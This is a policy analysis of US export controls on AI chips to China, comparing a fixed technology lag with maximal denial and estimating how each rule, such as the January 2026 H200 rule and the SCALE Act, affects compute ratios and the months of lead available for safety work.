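# Fixed lag or maximal denial: which AI chip controls buy more time for safety

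## What a technology lead is and how it could buy time for safety

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. The debate is over which AI chips Chinese firms may buy, and how many. Supporters of a *fixed lag* would let China buy chips a set number of generations or years behind the best American ones, so the limit would rise as the technology improves. Supporters of *maximal denial* want as large a lead as possible and would keep the limit where it is.

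One argument for a technology lead is that it gives a developer time to make AI safer. A developer that is well ahead, rather than barely ahead, can test a model for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse, or hold the model back for a while without being overtaken. Fixed lag and maximal denial would produce leads of different sizes, and possibly different durations, so they may also leave different amounts of time for this work.

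The choice became concrete in January 2026, when BIS opened the way for Chinese purchases of the H200, a data-centre chip designed by the American company Nvidia, and of its near equivalents. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD then asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's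 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Why chips matter, and how the rules measure them

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. A developer trains it by running data such as text or images through it and adjusting the numbers after each pass to improve the output. Both training a model and using it to answer questions consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, an enormous number of times. *Compute* is the total capacity for this arithmetic across all the chips a company or country can use. More compute lets a developer train larger models, test more ideas, and serve more customers at once.

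The official reason for limiting China's compute is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Buying time for safety is an additional argument for the limits, and a policy that serves the military aim does not necessarily buy that time.

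An export licence is the government's permission for a particular sale. The exporter describes the goods and the buyer to BIS and may ship only after BIS approves. Approval depends largely on the standard that officials apply. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. *Case-by-case review* is looser, and officials weigh each application on its merits.

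Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its *total processing performance*, or TPP. The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 follows the industry habit of counting each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so a step on more precise numbers gets a higher score. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. If it can work at several levels of precision, the highest score counts. BIS ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

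*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre company Introl, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the main licence threshold of 4,800. BIS also controls some slower chips if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, which stops buyers from getting round the threshold with many small, efficient chips.

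In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a second threshold far above the first. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export chips to China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch the data it works on. A chip with a high TPP and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, so TPP alone can overstate its performance in practice. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, is just below the TPP limit.

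The January rule also limits how many chips can be sold. For each product, the total processing performance an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

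### Four gaps that go by one name

There are at least four measures of a technology lead, and a country can be far ahead on one but barely ahead on another. People on both sides speak of "the lead" as though there were only one.

The first is the gap in chips, meaning how much faster the best American chip is than the best one China can buy or make in quantity. Analysts can state it as a ratio of total processing performance (TPP) or as a number of product generations. Export rules act on this gap most directly, because chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop and laboratories can test.

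The gap in total compute also depends on how many chips are sold. Four chips at a quarter of the speed have the same combined TPP as one fast chip, although the buyer pays for more electricity and loses some performance in passing data between them. If all 879,000 chips that BIS approved had been H200s and had shipped, they would have added about 13.9 billion TPP to China's stock. Under the same rule on chip speed, the quantity that had arrived by July was trivial, according to Kessler.

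A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a third country and sending its work over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this in November 2026, saying it wanted to stop buyers from using such arrangements to circumvent existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, and linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s and applies to total compute, whatever the speed of each chip.

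The third gap is in model capability, meaning what the best systems on each side can do. Equal compute does not produce equal models. A developer with better algorithms or data gets more from the same chips, while one with many customers has to use much of its compute to serve them, which leaves less for training. A follower can also take shortcuts that were closed to the leader, such as reading published research or training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. These factors tend to make the capability gap smaller than the compute gap, though a follower that manages its chips badly could end up further behind than its compute would suggest.

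The last gap is measured in months, and it is the one that matters for safety, because testing and repair take time. It can be measured backwards, as how long ago the leader was where the follower is today, or forwards, as how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The two measures match only if the follower now moves at the pace the leader kept up earlier. The same difference in capability may amount to a few weeks in a field that is advancing quickly, and to a year or more in a slow one.

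### Three rules over four years

The effect of a rule on the chip gap can be calculated. Suppose that American companies release one generation of chips a year and that each is 50 per cent faster than the last, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the best chip today scores 100 and the best chip China may buy is two generations old, that older chip scores 44.4.

A fixed lag of two generations raises this limit every year. Maximal denial keeps the limit at 44.4 if nobody tightens it further. A proposed *rolling technical threshold* would set the limit slightly above the best chip that China can make at scale. If the margin is 10 per cent and the limit is 44.4 today, China's own best chip scores 40.4. This limit would rise as Chinese chipmakers improve, so the table includes a slow case and a fast case. Each entry is the speed of the best American chip divided by the speed of the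 best chip on sale to China.

| Rule | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generations behind | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Frozen at today's limit | 2.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| 10% above China's best, which improves 20% a year | 2.25 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 10% above China's best, which improves 80% a year | 2.25 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

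The frozen limit's wide advantage in the table would mostly disappear once China's own chips were counted, because the table includes only the chips that China may buy. Even in the slow case, Chinese chipmakers would pass the frozen limit within a year, and by year 4 their best chip would score about 84 against the American 506. The ratio under a frozen limit would then be 6.0, roughly half the figure in the table and only a little more than the 5.5 under the rolling threshold. In the fast case, China's own chip would score 424 by year 4, and the ratio would be about 1.2 under either a frozen limit or a two-generation lag, because that chip would be better than any that either rule allowed China to buy.

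The choice of rule makes a large difference only while Chinese chips are well behind. The choice may also affect how long they stay behind, since a frozen limit gives Chinese firms more reason to buy from domestic chipmakers. The example's greatest weakness is that it assumes the rule doesn't affect the rate of Chinese progress.

American policy does not fit neatly into any row. It resembles a frozen limit in that the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 will not rise unless BIS rewrites it, and the looser treatment covers only chips that were already on the American market when BIS published the rule. Yet the ceiling is more than four times the old threshold, and Kessler defended the change in a BIS statement by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If BIS raises the ceiling again every few years, the result will be a fixed lag that advances in steps.

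### From a compute ratio to months

There is a simple way to turn a ratio of compute into time. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's training compute, and that the leader's compute has been growing fourfold a year. A year ago the leader had a quarter of what it has now, and two years ago a sixteenth. It therefore had a tenth, the follower's present level, somewhat less than two years ago. In general:

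months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(annual growth in training compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At fourfold annual growth, roughly the pace of the largest training runs in the decade or so to 2024, a tenfold ratio gives a lead of 12 × 2.30 / 1.39, or about 20 months. At threefold growth the same ratio gives 25 months, and at fivefold growth 17. A government that holds the ratio steady will therefore see its lead in months shrink if training runs start to grow faster.

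If both sides have equal numbers of chips, the constant ratio of 2.25 in the example gives a lead of about 7 months. A frozen limit yields a ratio of 6.0 after four years if Chinese progress is slow, which gives a lead of nearly 16 months. If Chinese progress is fast, the ratio is 1.2 and the lead is less than two months. Equal numbers are a large assumption, since American companies may well buy more chips, which would make the gap in total compute wider than the gap in chip speed.

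The formula's most important omission is algorithms. Suppose that better methods triple the output of each unit of compute every year, and that both sides learn them at the same time. Effective compute would then grow twelvefold a year, and a tenfold ratio would give a lead of only 11 months. If the leader kept its methods secret, its lead in algorithms would add to its lead in compute. Distillation and theft would shorten the lead. The formula also uses the leader's past growth, so it gives the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A follower whose compute grows only threefold a year would need 25 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would have advanced further by then.

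The formula also describes only one moment, and a lead can shrink over time. The *erosion rate* is how fast it shrinks. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's fivefold, a tenfold compute advantage falls to eightfold after one year, and the lead drops from 20 months to 18. At that rate, the lead would last about ten years. If the same 20-month lead shrank by ten months a year, it would last two years.

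### From a lead to safety work

A fixed lag or maximal denial can make AI models safer only if the controls create a lead, the lead lasts, and the leader uses it to work on safety.

The first link requires that the controls limit Chinese firms' access to advanced chips. They do not if those firms can get equivalent chips from another country, smuggle American ones, or rent them abroad. They also do little if China would not have bought the restricted chips anyway. A fixed lag deliberately weakens this link by letting China have better chips every year.

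Supporters of a fixed lag hope that a smaller lead could last longer, because a Chinese company that can buy a decent American chip has less reason to pay for the development of a Chinese one. Supporters of maximal denial doubt that sales slow China's chipmakers very much, and they prefer to start with a larger lead. The two sides disagree about whether the size of the lead or the rate at which it erodes will matter more over the years in which advanced AI arrives.

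The third link depends on the leader's behaviour, which chip rules do not directly control. A developer's *safety margin* is the part of its lead that it could use for testing, safeguards or delay without being overtaken. This margin is always smaller than the lead. A developer that estimates its lead over China at 12 to 20 months can count on only 12, and it will want to keep some of those in reserve in case the estimate is wrong. The nearest competitor may also be another American company. If that company is three months behind, the leader can pause for about three months before that competitor catches up, however far back China is, unless the two agree to slow down together or the government makes them. A company with a comfortable lead may instead use it to build a more powerful model sooner.

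## The case for a fixed lag

Supporters of a fixed lag would give up part of the American lead in chips so that Chinese companies keep buying from American suppliers. Their precedent is the policy before October 2022, when American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) calls this approach "relative advantage". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, then announced that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible. The second Trump administration has partly returned to the earlier approach.

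The case rests mainly on the health of American industry. It bears on AI safety only through the hope of a slower erosion rate.

### What the sales are meant to achieve

A chip company spends heavily on a design before it sells a single unit, so a larger market spreads the cost and pays for more research into the next generation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses this point in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* to argue that a sale to China earns the American company money for research and takes away a customer that its Chinese rival needs in order to grow large enough to compete abroad.

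In December 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told House lawmakers that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year, as Cameron reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026). That is a seller's estimate of the whole market, and a fixed lag would open only the part that wants older chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter, a pace that would bring in under $10 billion a year. The US government also takes 25 per cent of these sales, a share Huang negotiated with President Trump, who first asked for half. ITIF wants the government to stop taking a cut and raise its money through ordinary taxes.

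The revenue argument also depends on spare factory capacity. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each chip sold to China is one fewer for American customers, and Nvidia's income hardly changes. The January 2026 rule puts American orders first, for factory capacity as well as for finished chips. That protects American buyers, but it means sales to China bring in extra money for research mainly when American demand is weak.

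Huang and David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, put more weight on software. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, a technology-policy consultant who favours a sliding scale, writes that they argued the United States should sell China less advanced chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang pointed out that nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China. Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips using its software platform, CUDA, and the many tools that others have built on top of it. To move a model to another company's chips, engineers have to rewrite and test code. A Chinese developer that can keep buying from Nvidia avoids this work, and the code it publishes runs best on American hardware.

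There is some evidence that switching away from American chips is hard. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited a press report about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in an August 2025 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). According to the report, DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, and had failed because of persistent technical problems. Moolenaar drew a different lesson from Huang's. If Chinese developers have no good alternative to American chips, the United States can refuse to sell them better chips without losing many customers. The software argument is strongest when Huawei's chips are nearly good enough to switch to, which they were not in 2025.

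Supporters also expect sales to weaken China's push for self-sufficiency. ITIF accepts that no export policy will keep China dependent on American chips forever and aims only to delay its independence. Triolo says the October 2022 controls turned every restricted Chinese chip factory into a place where Chinese toolmakers could test and improve their machines. Sales can have this effect only if Beijing lets its companies buy, and it has often discouraged them. Triolo thinks American talk of addicting China to American chips offended Chinese officials, who probably told companies not to buy the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

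The last argument for a fixed lag is that companies can plan around it. ITIF proposes a waiting period of 6 or 12 months after a chip's release, during which American companies would be first in line. A chipmaker would know when it could sell each product to China and would not need to spend money on a special version for that market. Triolo proposes that officials regularly review the limits with a standing panel of technical experts, because a fixed number soon goes out of date in a fast-moving industry. He extends the argument for predictability to allies, since American rules have drawn in Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies, which have had to guess what Washington would restrict next.

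ITIF and Triolo would set very different limits, however. ITIF would make China wait a year at most. Triolo suggests treating only Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generation as cutting-edge. He expects these successors to the current Blackwell chips in late 2026 and 2028. If BIS adopted that definition, it could license Blackwell chips for China while American companies were still installing them.

### From the H20 to the H200

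Nvidia redesigned a chip for China to fit under the American controls of October 2022, and did so again with the H20 when BIS tightened them a year later. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which suits running a finished model more than training a new one.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring Nvidia to get a licence. Officials reversed the decision in July. Huang had told Trump that the H20 was inferior to Nvidia's best processors and that bans helped Chinese competitors, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*. The White House said it had relaxed the restrictions partly because China had eased its own limits on exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. The government issued licences in August, after Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue.

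Officials explained the new policy as a lag but did not all define it the same way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. By the end of the year, according to AI Frontiers, the administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. These rules can give different results. If Nvidia released several better chips at once, an existing chip could fall from second-best to fourth-best overnight, though its age would barely have changed.

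On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. This was a larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because Nvidia no longer had to slow the chip down. Triolo credits Huang and Sacks with persuading him by arguing that the H200 was already a generation, or more than 18 months, behind the frontier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

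ITIF supports the direction of the change but complains that nobody can tell whether it is meant to gain leverage in trade talks, raise money or preserve American leadership. All three purposes played a part in the H20 episode. If officials renegotiate the lag with each trade dispute, companies will not get the predictability that its supporters promise.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

Chips below the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth qualify for case-by-case review only when they are exported from the United States to buyers located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

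The laboratory that tests the chips before export must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller. It can test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. If BIS withdraws a laboratory's approval, exporters who use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

Exporters must also investigate their customers. They have to confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and describe how the buyer will guard the chips and screen remote users. They must list any planned remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out its chips must promise not to share a model trained on them with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Triolo doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies reveal their customers this way.

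These checks did not exclude companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported. These four listed companies account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The department replied that its rule adds significant security requirements for applicants.

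The approvals are possible because the rule defines military users through BIS's own regulations rather than the Pentagon's list. Supporters of a lag disagree about that list. ITIF would ban all sales to the companies on it, however old the chip. Triolo thinks the inclusion of large consumer companies is a sign that Washington has stretched the idea of national security too far.

### How much compute the cap allows

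The clearest objection to a fixed lag is that China could make up for a generation's delay by buying more chips, since the lag limits each chip's speed but not the number sold. Triolo himself says that Chinese companies can get "good enough" results from larger quantities of less advanced chips.

The January rule caps volume at half of a product's American sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts American shipments from the product's commercial launch to the date of the application, so the allowance is a running total that does not renew each year. It stops growing when Americans stop buying the product. A chip designed only for China would have no allowance, because it would have no American sales.

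AI Frontiers estimates that the cap could permit as many as 2 million H200s, which implies about 4 million in the United States. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, which AI Frontiers puts 32 per cent ahead of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in volume production. The allowance therefore equals about 2.6 million 910Cs. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. The allowance equals about 13 years of Huawei's production at the lower rate and a little over three at the higher rate.

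The effect on the overall balance depends on how much of America's compute consists of chips that China may also buy. Let *c* be China's compute as a share of American compute before any sales, and *f* the fraction of American compute in products that BIS will license. If China uses its full allowance, then:

China's share of American compute = *c* + *f*/2

AI Frontiers puts the American advantage at roughly 10 to 1, so *c* is about 10 per cent. The last column of the table converts each ratio into months using the formula from the previous section, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year and that each country devotes the same fraction of its compute to training.

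| US compute in licensable products (*f*) | China's share after full purchases | American advantage | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 to 1 | 20 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 8 to 1 | 18 |
| 10% | 15% | 6.7 to 1 | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 to 1 | 14 |
| All | 60% | 1.7 to 1 | 4 |

Licensing one or two old products would shorten the American lead by a few months. The danger is the case in the last row, where BIS keeps the 50 per cent cap and licenses each new generation in turn. Most American compute would then eventually count towards the Chinese allowance, and the lead would shrink to a few months. AI Frontiers makes the same criticism without the arithmetic, arguing that half of American sales is too generous and would become more so if BIS approved faster chips. BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of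 the United States", a modest aim that would permit near equality.

In the rule's favour, *f* should fall over time if BIS leaves the rule unchanged, because American companies are now installing newer chips that it does not cover. China has also not come near the limit. According to Cameron, BIS had approved nearly 580,000 H200s, less than a third of the 2 million that AI Frontiers considers possible. Nvidia shipped only a small part of the approved chips.

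### A limit set by what China can make

Another objection is that a chip can be old by American standards and still be better than anything made in China. The H200 has 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Huawei also forecasts that its chips will improve more slowly than Nvidia's, so a limit that follows Nvidia would allow exports of chips that are further ahead of Chinese ones each year.

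Moolenaar had raised this objection to the H20 in a July 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He wrote that officials were wrong to judge the chip against other American chips and should instead compare it with what Chinese companies could make in useful quantities. By that standard, the H20 was well ahead on memory. He also doubted that a ban would send its buyers to Huawei, because Huawei could not make enough chips to serve them.

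Triolo replies that the H200 belongs to an outdated generation, that its likely buyers are private companies with mostly civilian uses, and that selling it would not "hand China a major AI win". But the chip's age alone does not determine how much a sale adds to Chinese compute. That also depends on which chips the buyer would otherwise have used, and if those are scarce 910Cs, the H200 adds a great deal. Triolo's own remark about larger quantities of weaker chips implies that the number sold matters more than the generation.

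Moolenaar's August letter proposed the rolling technical threshold instead of a limit tied to American technology. BIS would compare American chips with China's best mass-produced chip on four measures BIS already uses: TPP, performance density (roughly, TPP per unit of chip area), memory bandwidth, and the speed of connections between chips. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess what China could make, and BIS would reset the limit. AI Frontiers supports a slightly stricter version, in which American chips could match but not exceed China's widely available ones. Both versions ignore prototypes, so a Chinese company could not raise the limit by building a handful of impressive chips.

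In April 2026, Moolenaar introduced a bill that specifies the margin, the Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act. It would allow an exported chip to have up to 110 per cent of the performance of a chip that China makes in volume, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026). With the 910C as the benchmark, the TPP limit would be about 13,200.

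| Rule | H200, in January 2026 | Blackwell, once its successor is on sale |
|---|---|---|
| One generation behind the best American chip | Eligible | Eligible |
| 12 months after release, as ITIF proposes | Eligible | Eligible |
| January 2026 rule, TPP below 21,000 | Eligible for case-by-case review | Too fast, unless BIS raises the limit |
| 110% of the Huawei 910C, TPP up to about 13,200 | Too fast | Too fast, unless Huawei catches up |

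The H200 exceeds the rolling threshold, and would qualify only once Huawei's best chip had about 20 per cent more processing power (TPP) and 36 per cent more memory bandwidth. If both improved by 20 per cent a year, the slow case in the previous section, the memory requirement would delay the sale for nearly two years. Under the American-pegged rules, by contrast, Nvidia's progress alone is enough to make a better chip available to China.

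The rolling threshold preserves part of the commercial argument for selling chips to China, because Huawei would always face an American competitor with a slightly better chip, mature software and far greater production. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) includes crowding out Chinese suppliers in its statement of policy.

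American companies might have little to sell. Like the January rule, the bill would cap each product's sales to China at half its American sales, so a chip made specially for China would have no allowance. Nvidia would have to offer a chip that American customers had also bought. Its H100 does arithmetic about as fast as the H200, and both would be over the limit. The A100, which dates from 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000 and would qualify, but it is much slower than the 910C. A rolling threshold can keep Chinese developers on American software only if there is a product just below the threshold, and the bill discourages chipmakers from designing one.

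### Putting a ceiling on total compute

Even a rolling threshold allows China to accumulate chips, which Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". His August letter therefore proposed capping China's total compute, from its own factories and from imports, at 10 per cent of America's. He also wanted the rolling threshold to apply to Chinese companies that rent American chips over the internet. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented compute borrows from his proposed cap by limiting total TPP.

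AI Frontiers proposes a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below today's, which would allow some exports. By the same formula, 8 to 1 would preserve about 18 months and Moolenaar's 10 to 1 about 20. Both would preserve far more time than an uncapped lag.

The SCALE Act is much stricter than the letter. Licences would face a presumption of denial if they took the AI hardware of China and other adversaries above 5 per cent of the American total, a ratio of 20 to 1. AI Frontiers puts the current ratio between 9 and 12 to 1, so China alone already has about 8 to 11 per cent. American compute would have to roughly double relative to China's before the bill allowed ordinary licensing. Until then, the bill would work much like maximal denial, although its stated aim is to keep adversaries reliant on American chips.

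Any such ceiling depends on numbers that nobody outside China knows well. The government would have to estimate the chips already installed, Huawei's output, smuggling, and how long chips last. Under Moolenaar's 10 per cent ceiling, an estimate of 12 to 1 would allow some sales and an estimate of 9 to 1 would stop them all. The SCALE Act adds another uncertain test, because a Chinese chip counts as a benchmark only if its makers can supply at least 25 per cent of annual demand. If that demand is roughly the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered plus Huawei's output, Huawei's share would be 9 per cent on the Commerce Department's estimate of its output and 29 per cent on SemiAnalysis's. On the Commerce Department's estimate, no Chinese chip would qualify, and the bill would require the government to refuse all AI chip exports to China.

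AI Frontiers acknowledges that American intelligence agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial estimate, and that one mistake in an annual figure would affect a year's worth of orders. The SCALE Act would make some mistakes last longer, because the chip limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the Commerce Secretary told Congress that a specific security threat required it. If officials overrated a Huawei chip one year, the inflated limit would normally stay in place.

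AI Frontiers concludes that policymakers should choose a conservative ratio if they mainly fear underestimating China, and a looser one if they mainly fear losing sales. A policy meant to buy time has good reason to be conservative, because exported chips keep working for years. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that had reached China before the 2023 controls. BIS can approve a delayed sale later, but it cannot recall an exported chip. However, a customer that has waited too long may have rebuilt its software around Huawei and may no longer want the American chip.

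## The case for maximal denial

A fixed lag would revive a policy that the United States abandoned, at least in official language, on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) told a technology summit that the country had followed a "sliding scale", on which it needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said that this approach no longer suited the times and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced processors and memory.

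Sullivan's reason was the "foundational nature" of those chips. He expected a handful of technologies in computing, biotechnology and clean energy to decide most of the country's success over the coming decade. Progress in any of them speeds up work in many other fields. Faster chips help researchers find drugs and design materials, but they also help weapons designers, so a seller cannot easily limit the benefit to harmless uses.

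This explains why chips deserve stricter treatment than most goods, but not why the lead should be as large as possible. A country might need a comfortable lead in a foundational technology and gain little by doubling it. Sullivan hinted at a further motive when he praised the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He said export controls could impose costs on adversaries, and he did not mention AI safety. A government that wants to impose costs has no obvious reason to stop at two generations.

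### Why supporters count total compute

Supporters of maximal denial now usually base their case mainly on AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a training run in 2030 may need millions. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. CFR sees compute as the only firm American advantage, and on this view selling it to China would give that advantage away.

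On this view, the speed of any single chip matters little, because engineers can join slower chips into large clusters. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that how many chips China can accumulate matters far more than which ones it can buy. Total compute matters for more than training. Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, and that a country with ten times the compute can test roughly ten times as many ideas, or test the same ideas at a larger scale.

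Running a finished model also takes compute. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own, occupies chips for as long as it runs, and models often do better when they can spend more computation on a problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that if AI systems do more of the work of AI research, the compute available to run them could determine who has the better models.

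IFP also expects a large compute advantage to let the United States host more frontier AI companies than China. This has a drawback for safety, because each additional American frontier developer is another rival to any American developer that wants to pause.

Carnegie Endowment adds that the returns from chips compound, because more chips make better products, better products earn more revenue, and revenue pays for more research. If so, a small concession today becomes a larger one later, which is the best reason to want the widest possible lead rather than a comfortable one.

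A single sale does not obviously grow in this way. Suppose China buys chips equal to 10 per cent of American compute, and American compute then grows 2.3-fold a year, the rate IFP assumed for the installed stock of Nvidia chips in 2026. Those chips would equal about 4 per cent of American compute after one year and less than 1 per cent after three. Extra revenue would not restore their share, because a Chinese company cannot spend it on American chips that Washington refuses to license. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never his company's problem and that bans on chip shipments were.

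The compounding argument still holds in a narrower form. Better training methods remain useful after the chips used to develop them are retired, and they raise the output of every chip a company buys afterwards. Developers have used each recent generation of chips for frontier training for about four years, so a chip sold today could still be in use when AI agents do much of the research. Yearly sales would also keep up China's share of compute, even though each batch would matter less over time.

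### What sales would do to the compute ratio

In October 2025 Nvidia was lobbying to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compared the compute that each country would acquire during 2026 under nine scenarios. IFP assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumed that three-quarters of the American chips that did not reach China would stay in the United States, and that partner countries would take the rest. One formula reproduces its results:

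American advantage = 0.75 × *P* × (1 − *s*) / (*C* + *s* × *P*)

*P* is American output, *C* is Chinese output, and *s* is the share of American output that reaches China. If *s* is zero, the American advantage is 0.75 × 6.89 / 0.167, or 31 to 1. The formula assumes that factories cannot make extra chips for China. If they can, American buyers lose no chips and the factor (1 − *s*) drops out.

The table adds three cases to IFP's scenarios, using the same formula and amount of smuggling. One is the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in April 2025, by IFP's count. The others are one million and two million H200s, which are estimates of the most that the January 2026 rule could permit, from IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) and AI Frontiers respectively. The added cases compare chips by total processing performance (TPP). The lower end of each range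 assumes fixed supply, and the last column converts the ratio into months as before, with training compute growing fourfold a year.

| What reaches China in 2026 | American advantage in new compute | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 to 1 | 30 |
| Smuggled chips only (4% of American output) | 11.2–11.7 to 1 | 21 |
| Smuggled chips and 1.3 million H20s | 10.0–10.5 to 1 | 20 |
| Smuggled chips and 1 million H200s | 6.7–7.3 to 1 | 17 |
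| Smuggled chips and 2 million H200s | 4.7–5.3 to 1 | 13–14 |
| B30As (16% of American output) | 3.3–4.0 to 1 | 10–12 |
| B30As, with heavy Chinese stockpiling (28%) | 1.7–2.4 to 1 | 5–8 |
| B30As and other companies' chips (45%) | from 1.6 to 1 down to a Chinese lead of 1.1 to 1 | 4 or less |

The 16 per cent in the first B30A row corresponds to 26 per cent of Nvidia's sales, the share of its revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 28 per cent corresponds to 45 per cent of sales. IFP based that share on 2024, when several makers of chipmaking tools earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue from Chinese customers who were stockpiling against further restrictions.

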